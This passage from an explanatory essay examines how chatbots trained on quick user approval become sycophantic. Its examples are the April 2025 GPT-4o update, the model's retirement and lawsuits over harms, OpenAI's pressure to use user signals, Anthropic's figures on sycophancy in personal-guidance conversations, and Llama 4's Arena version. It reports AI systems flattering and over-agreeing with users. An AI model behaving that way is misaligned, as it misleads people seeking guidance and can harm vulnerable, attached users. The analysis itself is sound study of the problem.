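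The protesters were a self-selected sample too. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity because, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, only paying users could get the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, and a small minority with a strong attachment to a model can protest very loudly.

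The Journal's report also gives a reason that isn't in OpenAI's announcement. People briefed on the decision said the company had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harms among ChatGPT users. OpenAI disputes how far its chatbot caused such harms. If the claims are right, GPT-4o did the most harm to some of the users who were most attached to it.

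### How companies weigh quick approval now

OpenAI says it adjusted its training after the April update so that user feedback would not have too much influence. It soon faced commercial pressure to do the opposite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In a December memo obtained by Schechner and colleagues, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and gave a top place on Arena as an example of the aim.

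A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. The 2026 announcement says that feedback from some paying users who missed GPT-4o directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so people who want a friendlier chatbot can have one without it being imposed on everybody. But a user who picks a friendly setting on the first day is making another quick judgement.

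None of these statements specifies how much weight user feedback has in training or how long OpenAI follows users before counting them as satisfied. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the promised emphasis on long-term satisfaction took effect.

Anthropic has published figures on sycophancy in conversations where people ask its chatbot for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results Willison quoted in May 2026. Sycophancy was most common where there is rarely a fact to check, and where users are least likely to discover later that the chatbot was wrong. The figures don't show whether users' approval contributed to the sycophancy.

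### Tracing the cause from outside

The April update almost certainly made GPT-4o more sycophantic, since the behaviour became noticeably worse when OpenAI released it. Identifying which change was responsible is much harder, because OpenAI made several at once. Its engineers had made many candidate versions with slightly different recipes, and the natural test would be to compare versions with and without the thumbs signal, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

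Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version that OpenAI restored. According to OpenAI, the thumbs signal was new in April, so it can't explain the sycophancy in the March version. Training on side-by-side choices might explain it, but so might something unrelated to users' votes. Blank and colleagues produced a sycophantic model without any human votes, and an outsider who saw only the finished chatbot could easily have blamed its users.

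Outsiders misread the evidence in April 2025. After OpenAI's temporary fix, someone extracted the old and new system prompts, and the old one included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". Willison thought this line had caused the flattery, a reasonable guess because it had disappeared just as the behaviour improved. He later added a correction, after OpenAI confirmed that the line wasn't the cause.

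With Llama 4, outsiders could at least compare the experimental model's published answers with the downloadable version's. The comparison can reveal differences in length, tone and accuracy, but not which training data produced them or whether Meta rejected a plainer version that voters liked less.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and most of them attracted far less attention than the one in April. Nobody would have reason to investigate a model that learned from quick approval and became clearer or kinder. Case reports can therefore show that a bad release can receive favourable quick judgements, as happened in April 2025, but not how often such judgements mislead developers.
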